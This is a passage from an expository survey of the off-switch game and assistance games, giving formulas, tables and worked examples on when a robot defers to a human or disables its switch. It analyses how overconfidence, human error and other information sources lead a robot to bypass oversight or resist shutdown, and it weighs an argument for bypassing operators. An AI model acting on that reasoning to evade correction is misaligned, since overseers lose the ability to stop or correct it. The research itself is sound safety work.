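Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that an optimal pair is the best that human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Fisac and colleagues show what can go wrong without such coordination. In their example, a human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The button colors can match the object colors or be swapped, as long as both players use the same convention. If they use different conventions, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

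Even when actions have an obvious meaning, the human and robot still need a shared convention for interpreting them. Suppose θ = 0.1, so the human strongly prefers staples. If the human makes two staples and the robot then makes 90, the total payoff is 82.8. If they use the reverse convention, in which the human makes two paperclips to request staples, the total is 0.2 + 81 = 81.2, and neither player can gain by switching alone. But if the human makes two staples and the robot follows the reverse convention, it makes 90 paperclips and the total is 10.8. People often settle on the most natural convention without discussion, and Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to do the same.

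*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies whether two players can learn to coordinate through repetition. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward, which the robot in the 2016 game could not see. The paper compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

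They give efficient algorithms for both players that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than T. The human's algorithm plans for both players but rarely changes its plan, so the assistant has time to adapt. The shortfall grows roughly like T^(3/4) without any prior agreement, and like √T if the players share a code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The players therefore don't need to be coordinated from the start, but the result relies on the human following the prescribed algorithm.

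With several humans, the players no longer even share a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group with competing objectives as a possible extension, similar to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with conflicting interests. Suppose the paperclip robot maximises the sum of two people's rewards, where Ann has θ = 0.4 and Ben has θ = 0.7. Fifty of each item gives each person 50, for a total of 100, while 90 paperclips give Ann 36 and Ben 63, for a total of 99. If the robot knows both values of θ, it makes 50 of each. But if Ben convinces it that his θ is 0.9, it will expect a total of 117 from 90 paperclips and make those instead, and Ben gains 13 at Ann's expense. In the game with one human, the human has no reason to deceive the robot in this way, because they share the same reward.

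### Adding an off switch

The 2016 paper does not mention an off switch, and none of its theorems says whether a robot would let a human use one.

Studying shutdown requires adding an off switch to the game. The human can press the switch, and the game gains a state in which the robot is off and can do nothing. The robot may also have an action that disables the switch. This robot differs from the agents in earlier sections in two ways. First, being off does not in itself lower the robot's payoff, because that payoff is the human's reward, which continues to count whether or not the robot is running. Second, because the human knows θ, the human's decision whether to press the switch is evidence about θ, which can give the robot a reason to leave that decision to the human.

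The definition of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the robot will leave its off switch working. Disabling the switch is an action like any other, and the robot will take it if its belief about the human's reward parameters θ implies that doing so makes the human better off. That belief may be wrong if the prior or the model of the human is wrong. The theorems about optimal policy pairs don't rule this out, because they assume a human who presses the switch exactly when the joint plan requires it.

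The problem of conventions also applies to a switch that only sends the robot a message. The robot's policy determines what the message means, and a pair of policies can be optimal even if pressing the "off" button means "make more staples". A switch that cuts the power avoids this problem because it works however the robot interprets it.

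## The off-switch game with a rational human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; published in conference proceedings in 2017) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot can take one action but does not know whether the action would help or harm the human it works for. The human knows, but cannot simply write down their preferences for the robot. Whether the robot has a reason to let the human stop it depends on how the human decides and on how unsure the robot is.

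### Moves and payoffs

Let U_a be the utility of the action to the human, which may be positive or negative. If the robot is off, the utility is 0. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without asking, for instance by disabling the switch.
- It can propose the action and wait for the human to decide.
- It can switch itself off.

If the robot waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff.

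| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human can use the switch only if the robot allows it. Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that the game is meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the system has to be able to bypass it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the same model fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

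The robot's belief is a probability distribution over U_a. Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth U_a. Acting at once then has an expected value of E[U_a], switching off has a value of 0, and waiting has an expected value of E[π(U_a) U_a]. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

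If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, the robot acts at once when E[U_a] is positive and switches itself off when E[U_a] is negative. The size of Δ also matters, because it is the most the robot would give up to leave the decision with the human. The same quantity can be written as the smaller of two differences:

Δ = min{E[−U_a (1 − π(U_a))], E[U_a π(U_a)]}

The left-hand term is the robot's gain from waiting instead of acting, which comes entirely from the cases where the human stops it. The right-hand term is the robot's gain from waiting instead of switching itself off.

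### A human and a faulty fuse

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human lets the robot act only when the action is good, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Δ is 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot waits.

If the human is replaced with a faulty fuse that cuts the robot's power at random with probability 0.2, a robot that waits gets to act 80% of the time, but the action is no better than average when it does. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so Δ is −0.8 and the robot has a reason to bypass the fuse. The human also switches the robot off a fifth of the time, but in exactly the cases where the action would do harm.

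Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random cut-off to a lightning strike. If the cut-off leaves the robot on with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U_a], which is never more than the larger of E[U_a] and 0. The robot therefore never gains by waiting, however uncertain it is.

Uncertainty about the human's preferences affects a robot's choice only if someone who knows more can step in, so uncertainty alone is not enough to make it defer. A robot facing the fuse, like the apprentice robot working alone after a demonstration, can learn nothing more about its reward, so it behaves as if the action were certain to be worth 4.

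### The theorem

A rational human, in this game, lets the robot act if U_a is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Theorem 1 states two results for a robot facing such a human:

1. Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes about U_a.
2. Δ is positive if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful.

If the action is good, waiting gives the robot the same payoff as acting and a higher one than switching off. If the action is harmful, waiting gives the same payoff as switching off and a higher one than acting. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is better on average than both if the robot considers both cases possible.

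The formula for Δ also simplifies to the smaller of two products: the probability of harm times the average harm, and the probability of benefit times the average benefit. In the example, these are 0.2 × 20 = 4 and 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ is 4. The robot's belief affects Δ only through these two products.

Even a confident robot will therefore wait. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's utility to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking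 without asking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a version of the game in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch.

### Deferring as a way of learning

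Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their argument as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information, which says that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth uses a version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose an action f and can first observe a signal E. The theorem states that

Σ p(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

where the sum is over all possible signals and each maximum is over the available actions. The reason is that, whatever the signal turns out to be, the person can still choose the action they would have chosen without it. They change their choice only if the signal makes another action look better.

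In the off-switch game, the signal is the human's decision. The robot learns that the action is worth 10 if the human allows it and −20 if the human presses the switch. The robot would then make the same choice as the human, acting in the first case and switching itself off in the second. Deferring is therefore worth exactly as much as learning the human's decision and then choosing freely.

Neth objects that the analogy is imperfect because a robot that defers also gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. This option has no value if the human is always right, but it can have value if the human's answer might be misleading.

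Neth also questions whether AI agents will meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Gathering the information must be free and must not change the available options or anyone's preferences, but Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants. The agent must also maximise expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can have reason to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. An agent that does not use precise probabilities can also have reason to refuse. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. No known algorithm can do this exactly and quickly in general, so an agent that understood its own limits would allow for some chance of updating incorrectly.

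Most of these objections are weaker against Theorem 1 than against the analogy. If the human's decision takes effect automatically, the robot doesn't have to update its beliefs or make a second choice. Waiting is then at least as good as either alternative whatever U_a turns out to be, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid it. Neth distinguishes this version of the game from one in which the robot hears the human's answer and then decides for itself what to do. The objections to expected utility and Bayesian updating matter in the second version. Which version applies to a real system depends partly on whether its switch cuts the power or only sends a message.

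### How certainty weakens the incentive

Theorem 1 guarantees that Δ is not negative, but not that it is large. Suppose that the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a rational human,

Δ = σ φ(|μ|/σ) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With a mean of 1, Δ falls quickly as the robot becomes more certain.

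| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 reduces the incentive by a factor of about 20, because harmful outcomes become both rarer and milder. With a standard deviation of 2, raising the mean from 1 to 4 also reduces Δ, from 0.40 to about 0.02. A negative mean gives the same Δ as a positive mean of the same size. With a negative mean, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and it gains from waiting because the human may know that the action is good.

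Corollary 1 covers the limiting case, in which the robot is certain that the action is worth some amount u. If the human lets it act with probability π, the general formula for Δ gives two cases:

- If u is positive, Δ = −u(1 − π).
- If u is negative, Δ = uπ.

(The 2016 paper mistakenly swaps these two expressions, which would make Δ positive even for a human who makes mistakes.) Neither expression can be greater than 0, and each equals 0 only if the human is certain to make the right choice, so a robot that is certain of u has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake. If it is sure that the action is worth 10 and the human wrongly stops it one time in a hundred, Δ is −0.1 and the robot acts without waiting. With a perfectly rational human, Δ is 0 and the robot is indifferent, so it would bypass the switch if waiting reduced its payoff even slightly.

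An off switch can be useful even when the robot knows exactly what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the human may know something about the world that the robot does not, and may therefore see that the robot's plan would be disastrous. Because U_a depends on the facts as well as on the human's preferences, such a robot can still gain by deferring if it allows for its ignorance of the facts.

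### The designer's trade-off

Since uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer, a designer might try to make a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how U_a varies across customers, perhaps from market research, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of their own U_a. The designer could program the robot to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are, which would make it less certain and increase Δ.

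"The Off-Switch Game" found that the robot produced the most value on average when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. As uncertainty increased beyond that point, the robot's incentive to defer to the human (Δ) continued to rise but the value fell, more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

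Suppose a customer orders a dish from a robot cook, which hears the order correctly 90% of the time. The right dish is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −1, and the robot may propose only one dish. A robot that uses the order sensibly proposes the dish it heard. Waiting for approval is worth 9 and cooking at once is worth 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, so Δ is 0.1. A robot that treats the order as noise proposes a dish at random. With two dishes on the menu, Δ rises to 0.5, but waiting is worth only 5. With ten dishes, Δ rises to 0.9 and waiting is worth only 1, since rejecting a wrong dish does not get the customer the right one.

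In the basic game, with one action and a perfectly rational human, additional uncertainty would not make the outcome worse, because the robot waits anyway and the human decides correctly. It makes the outcome worse when the robot must use its own judgement, either to choose what to propose or to decide whether to rely on a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their results as evidence that designing a system to let humans turn it off is likely to reduce its value. This conclusion seems too broad, because making an overconfident robot's beliefs more accurate increases both its value and its willingness to defer. Designers therefore face a trade-off only if they want more deference than accurate beliefs would produce.

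### A positive reason to keep the switch

An indifferent agent will give up its shutdown button for any gain, whereas a robot in the off-switch game loses Δ if it gives up the switch. In the earlier case, a route destroys the button's cable but yields an extra 0.1. If that extra value goes to the human and Δ is 4, the robot leaves the cable alone. If it found the switch broken, it would give up as much as 4 in value to repair it before acting. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make such repairs.

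The robot also has no reason to switch itself off or to provoke the human into doing so. In the example, waiting is worth 8 more than being off. Acting is worse than being off only when the action is harmful, and the human already presses the switch in exactly those cases.

But this protection depends on the size of Δ. With the normal belief above, a robot with a standard deviation of 2 would protect the cable, since its Δ of 0.40 is more than 0.1, while a robot with a standard deviation of 1 would destroy it. The indifferent agent's behaviour doesn't depend on such numbers or on whether the human has good reasons for pressing the button.

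Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the two approaches make different assumptions about what the agent can learn. The 2015 model of Soares and colleagues has no human from whom the agent could learn more about its utility, so indifference is the best achievable result. Filan replied that a robot that has learned everything it can from the human seems to end up in the same position.

The game also illustrates Thorstad's point that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. The robot in the example prefers acting to being off before the human decides, but prefers being off once the human has pressed the switch. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will object to defying a request even if the later consequences are the same. The off-switch game doesn't require the robot to care about this. The robot defers only because it expects a better outcome, so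 it would ignore a request it believed to be mistaken if it could.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 and its use as a guide to real systems rest on several premises:

- The robot maximises the human's utility.
- The robot's belief is correct. Theorem 1 holds for any belief about U_a, but the size of Δ depends on that belief. If the true probability of harm is 0.2 and the robot puts it at 0.001, it calculates a Δ of 0.02 instead of 4. The robot must also be right about how the human makes decisions.
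- The human is rational and informed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that the human does not have to know everything. If the human's information already includes everything relevant that the robot has observed, the robot can always defer without loss. In the reverse case, where the robot's information includes everything relevant that the human has observed, it never needs to defer.
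- There is only one decision, and asking costs nothing. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that a robot normally loses the chance to learn and act later when it shuts down, which a game with a single round leaves out. If asking costs more than Δ, the robot will act without asking.
- The human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about U_a.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the last premise an important limitation of their model. If the robot can learn about U_a in another way, it may disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of any other way to learn about U_a as a third condition for deference, besides the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

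Suppose records of the human's past choices would reveal half of the harmful cases in the running example. A robot that disabled the switch and consulted the records would still cause harm with probability 0.1, so its expected payoff would be 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 6. Waiting for the human is still worth 8, so Δ falls from 4 to 2. If the records revealed every harmful case, both options would be worth 8 and Δ would be 0. Other information cannot make Δ negative while the human is rational, informed and can be consulted without loss, because no policy can do better than 8. But with complete records the robot would have no incentive to keep the switch, so even a slight chance of human error would lead it to disable the switch and rely on the records.

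## Deference to a human who makes mistakes

By Theorem 1, a robot never loses by waiting for a rational, informed human to decide. Real people press the wrong button, misjudge what they see, or lack information that the robot has. A robot that allows for this will sometimes do better by not waiting, even though its only aim is to serve the human.

### A noisily rational human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first make the human noisily rational, so that they err less often when more is at stake. This human lets the robot act with probability

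π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β))

Here β measures how error-prone the human is. Fisac and colleagues used the opposite convention, in which a higher β meant a more rational human. As β approaches 0 the human becomes rational, and when β is very large they choose almost at random. In the running example, the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the action 12% of the time when it is good, but wrongly allows it only 2% of the time when it is harmful. Waiting is then worth about 7 and acting at once is worth 4, so the robot still waits. It stops waiting when β reaches about 19, where the two error rates are 37% and 26%.

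Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer, Δ, for a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it act. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the expected loss these corrections would cause if they came at random.

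The other term accounts for the fact that the human's choices aren't random. π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more. The formula multiplies the average slope by the variance σ², because a human who can tell good actions from bad ones is more useful to a robot that can't.

The proof uses the identity E[X f(X)] = E[X] E[f(X)] + σ² E[f′(X)], which holds for normal distributions. Setting X = U_a and f = π splits the value of waiting into μ E[π], which is the value if the human switched the robot off at random equally often, and σ² E[π′]. If μ is positive, the value of acting is μ, and subtracting it from the value of waiting gives the theorem.

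With a mean of 1, a human with β = 1 changes the incentive as follows.

| Standard deviation | Δ, rational human | σ² E[π′], β = 1 | μ Pr(C), β = 1 | Δ, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.23 |

The very uncertain robot still waits, though its incentive to do so is only about half as large. The other two act without waiting. If the mean were 0, the term that counts against waiting would be zero, and the robot would wait for any noisily rational human, however error-prone. Δ can be positive only if the average slope is positive, so the robot has no reason to wait for a human who is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones.

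Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler's choices have little to do with how well the car is driving, so the slope is small too. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the child has a limited ability to reason about the situation. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

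### Which mistakes matter

The normal belief and the smooth curve for π make the mathematics easy, but neither is especially realistic. Wängberg and colleagues allow any belief about U_a and any pattern of mistakes. They treat an irrational human as a rational player whose utility function is randomly either the true one or its exact opposite. This lets them use ordinary game theory without losing generality, because with only two options every mistake means choosing the worse one.

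They find that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is harmful, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

Suppose the human in the running example errs with probability e in both cases. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is worth 4, so the robot bypasses the human once e exceeds one third. (The printed theorem multiplies the harm by the probability that the human is right, but the proof has the correct version.) If the chance of harm is 0.02 instead of 0.2, waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e and acting is worth 9.4. The limit on e falls to about 4%, so a robot that is more confident in its action tolerates far fewer human mistakes.

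Of the two kinds of mistake, only stopping good actions gives a robot that would otherwise act a reason to bypass the human. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by bypassing them. If the human catches every harmful action but also stops more than half of the good ones, waiting is worth less than 4 and the robot bypasses them. An overcautious supervisor therefore risks losing control of the robot, while one who approves everything does not, but also provides no protection.

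### Whether bypassing the human is a failure

One view is that a robot that ignores the switch is doing what its designers built it to do, because its payoff is the human's utility. If the human errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2 and acting is worth 4, so the human gains 0.8 on average when the robot ignores the switch. A human who knew their own error rate would agree to this in advance. Forcing the robot to wait would preserve a check that, in this case, does more harm than good, just as a switch that lets a toddler stop a car in traffic puts the toddler in danger.

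The opposing view is that an off switch exists for cases where the robot is wrong, but the robot uses its possibly wrong estimates to decide whether to respect the switch. Suppose the true chance of harm is 0.2 and the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the human is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4. A robot that puts the chance of harm at 0.02 will tolerate a human error rate of only 4%, so the overconfidence that makes it dangerous also leads it to bypass the human, and it loses 2.8 on average.

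The toddler example is a weak answer to this, because the car's designers can decide in advance not to give a toddler a switch. They don't need a car that can work out whose instructions to follow.

Garber and colleagues add that the payoff function in such a model may leave out some of what people want, possibly including a wish to remain in charge. A robot could then raise the payoff while making people worse off by their own standards.

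Both sides can accept the arithmetic, and the argument for bypassing operators is correct for a robot whose estimates are accurate. But a robot with bad estimates makes the same calculation with the same confidence, and operators cannot tell the two robots apart before harm occurs unless they can check the estimates independently. The case for letting a robot bypass its operators therefore depends on how reliable that check is.

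### Obedience over many orders

The off-switch game has a single decision, so the robot can't learn from the human's past choices. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then decides what to do. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the human knows the weights, θ. The robot estimates θ from the orders and chooses the best action under that estimate.

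Hearing the order first does not change the error rate above which the robot does better to disobey. If the human in the running example errs one time in three and presses the switch, the robot should raise its probability of harm from 0.2 to one third. Acting is then worth ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0. At a higher error rate, acting is worth more than 0, so the robot ignores the press.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the average extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. The optimal robot acts on the average of θ under its current beliefs, and its advantage is never negative. They also prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human is not rational, a robot whose estimate of θ converges to the truth eventually obeys only the optimal orders. When the human makes more errors, the robot's advantage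 is eventually larger but takes longer to reach, because the orders are weaker evidence about θ.

A designer might worry more about the robot's behaviour early on, when it has seen few orders. Milli and colleagues recommend a simpler method than the optimal one, called maximum likelihood, in which the robot ignores its prior and picks the weights under which the orders it has seen are most probable. The method works only if the designer puts a large but finite limit on the size of the weights. This robot obeys the first order if some set of weights would make that order the best choice, and whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would obey it. The optimal robot may refuse a sensible first order because a strong prior can outweigh it.

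The simpler robot also acts the same way whatever value of β it assumes for the human, because a wrong β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change the optimal robot's actions, since β determines how far it moves from its prior.

These guarantees assume that the robot considers the right features. In simulations with ten actions and randomly drawn weights, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some earned less than a blindly obedient robot would have. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than a robot with the correct model and still reached the maximum advantage in the long run. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include features that may be irrelevant rather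 than risk leaving out ones that matter.

The simpler robot's early obedience also gives it a way to detect missing features. Suppose three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both others, so the robot cannot explain an order to take it. The human may have made a mistake, or may care about something the robot has left out.

Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders and count how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share of the orders is well below 1, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it uses its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were missing.

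The test only detects errors that leave the robot unable to explain some orders, so a robot whose model explains every order for the wrong reasons will pass. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

### Learned preferences and options that people can't rank

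In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human's first message is a set of comparisons, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot uses these to estimate the human's utility function with a Gaussian process, which produces a range of plausible curves instead of a single one. The robot can then try a new recipe, leave things as they are, or let the human choose. The human judges each option with some random error, so they often confuse options of nearly equal value.

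As in the original game, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never gains by deferring to someone who makes mistakes, and it won't defer even to a rational human if sending messages carries a penalty. A robot must be uncertain to defer to a fallible human, but even then it may not defer if the human is too unreliable.

In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three robots that represented their uncertainty in different ways sometimes did, and made broadly similar decisions. The paper concludes that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. It treats the single-estimate robot as equivalent to a neural network, but designers can build neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty. The simulation confirms what the proof already implies, so it is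 weak evidence about how real systems behave.

Another version replaces random errors with a limit on what the human can distinguish. Suppose a new recipe is worth 10 and the old one 9, but the human can't tell apart recipes that differ by less than 2. If the robot asks, the human finds both acceptable, and the model assigns deferring a pair of values, 10 and 9, each reduced by a small penalty for the imprecise answer. With a penalty of 0.5, the pair becomes 9.5 and 8.5. A robot that knew both recipes' values would cook the new one without asking and get 10.

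A robot that is unsure of the values needs a rule for comparing two numbers for deferring, a lower and a higher one, with a single number for its best alternative. Under a strict rule, it defers only if the lower number is at least as high as the alternative's, while under a lenient rule the higher number is enough. The designer's choice of rule can therefore decide whether the robot defers.

People may also judge options by several standards at once, such as taste and health. The results then apply only when one option is better by every standard; otherwise, the robot has no best choice. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that robots would defer more often in this setting, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the idea to a game in which the robot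 can also block or cause its own shutdown. It argues that safety requires preferences that leave some options unranked, and utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A robot may have reason to bypass even a human who makes no mistakes. In the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, the human is rational, but each player sees only part of the situation. In one example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following payoffs.

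| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the human allows it. Always waiting is worth 1 on average across both versions.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when it has modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, the human lets it run on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, which is the best they can do without talking to each other. When the assistant asks, the human can now infer that the code is modern.

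If the assistant can first tell the human which code it has, it can always defer, and the human can decide correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. If the human instead tells the assistant which version is running, the assistant can make every decision itself, also for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a player who can communicate everything they have observed can leave every decision to the other without loss. Since the payoff in this example is the same whoever decides, an assistant that cares only about the payoff has no reason to prefer leaving the human in control.

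More limited improvements in information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the human can see the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant waits with only one of two types of code. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one more message it can send changes its policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Better information lets the two players choose better when to run the code, but this may require the assistant to act alone more often.

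More information never lowers the payoff if both players respond to it optimally. But a human who doesn't consider why the assistant is asking can do worse with more information, which could give the assistant a reason to show them less. Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice, but their examples show that giving the human more information won't always make the assistant defer more.

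*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for overseeing. In its off-switch case, an assistant that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only about doubtful ones. Asking every time incurs more penalties, and the human can no longer take a question as a sign that something may be wrong, so they may shut down good proposals along with bad ones.

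### Repeated decisions and several robots

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, an AI agent either acts or asks, while the human decides whether to trust or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. The agent's underlying policy stays fixed, and the two players learn only when to ask and when to oversee.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone more often can't harm the human by doing so. The main condition is that a single shared function tracks what each player gains or loses by changing their own policy. A game in which both players receive the same reward meets this condition. The theorem therefore applies only if the designers have already aligned the players' incentives. Overman and Bayati present its conditions as specifications for designers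 to meet.

Another experiment used a grid in which the agent's fixed policy led it through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee there, and together they reached the goal without entering the lava. Even a poor supervisor can be worth asking if they reliably recognise the danger, which fits the role of the slope in Theorem 2.

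Human error has a less predictable effect on deference when there are two robots. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let each robot choose one of two actions or leave the choice to a human who is right with a fixed probability. They find a range of beliefs and human error rates for which both robots defer when each has a best action that doesn't depend on the other's. But when the robots believe their best actions may depend on each other's, as in rock-paper-scissors, a robot sometimes defers more as the human becomes less rational. A designer who tested each robot separately could therefore misjudge how the pair would respond to an unreliable supervisor.

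## Deference when the machine's model of human values is wrong or settled

A robot can be unsure what people want and still be wrong about what the possibilities are. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, a year before the off-switch game appeared. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and who expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. Such a system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, and would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

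Protests might persuade this system to change drugs, but not to stop, because in every possibility it considers, some drug is better than none. Its uncertainty lets it correct its guesses about what satisfies people, but doesn't let the programmers correct their mistake of making satisfaction the goal. This mistake is an example of misspecification, an error in a system's prior, reward model or model of the human that the system cannot correct by learning.

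### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey expresses the objection as a series of small games. As in Milli and colleagues' work, a human gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. Carey adds a shutdown order, which the human can give only in certain states, and a chance that the programmers have given the robot the wrong reward function.

The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows the value of θ. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it has 2 + 52θ because of a sign error. A faulty robot has the correct prior over θ but doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

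Under the faulty formula, the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes it whatever the human orders. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never get more than 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever orders they give, and −1.05 at best.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky action but before it does any harm. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the human loses 50 just as often.

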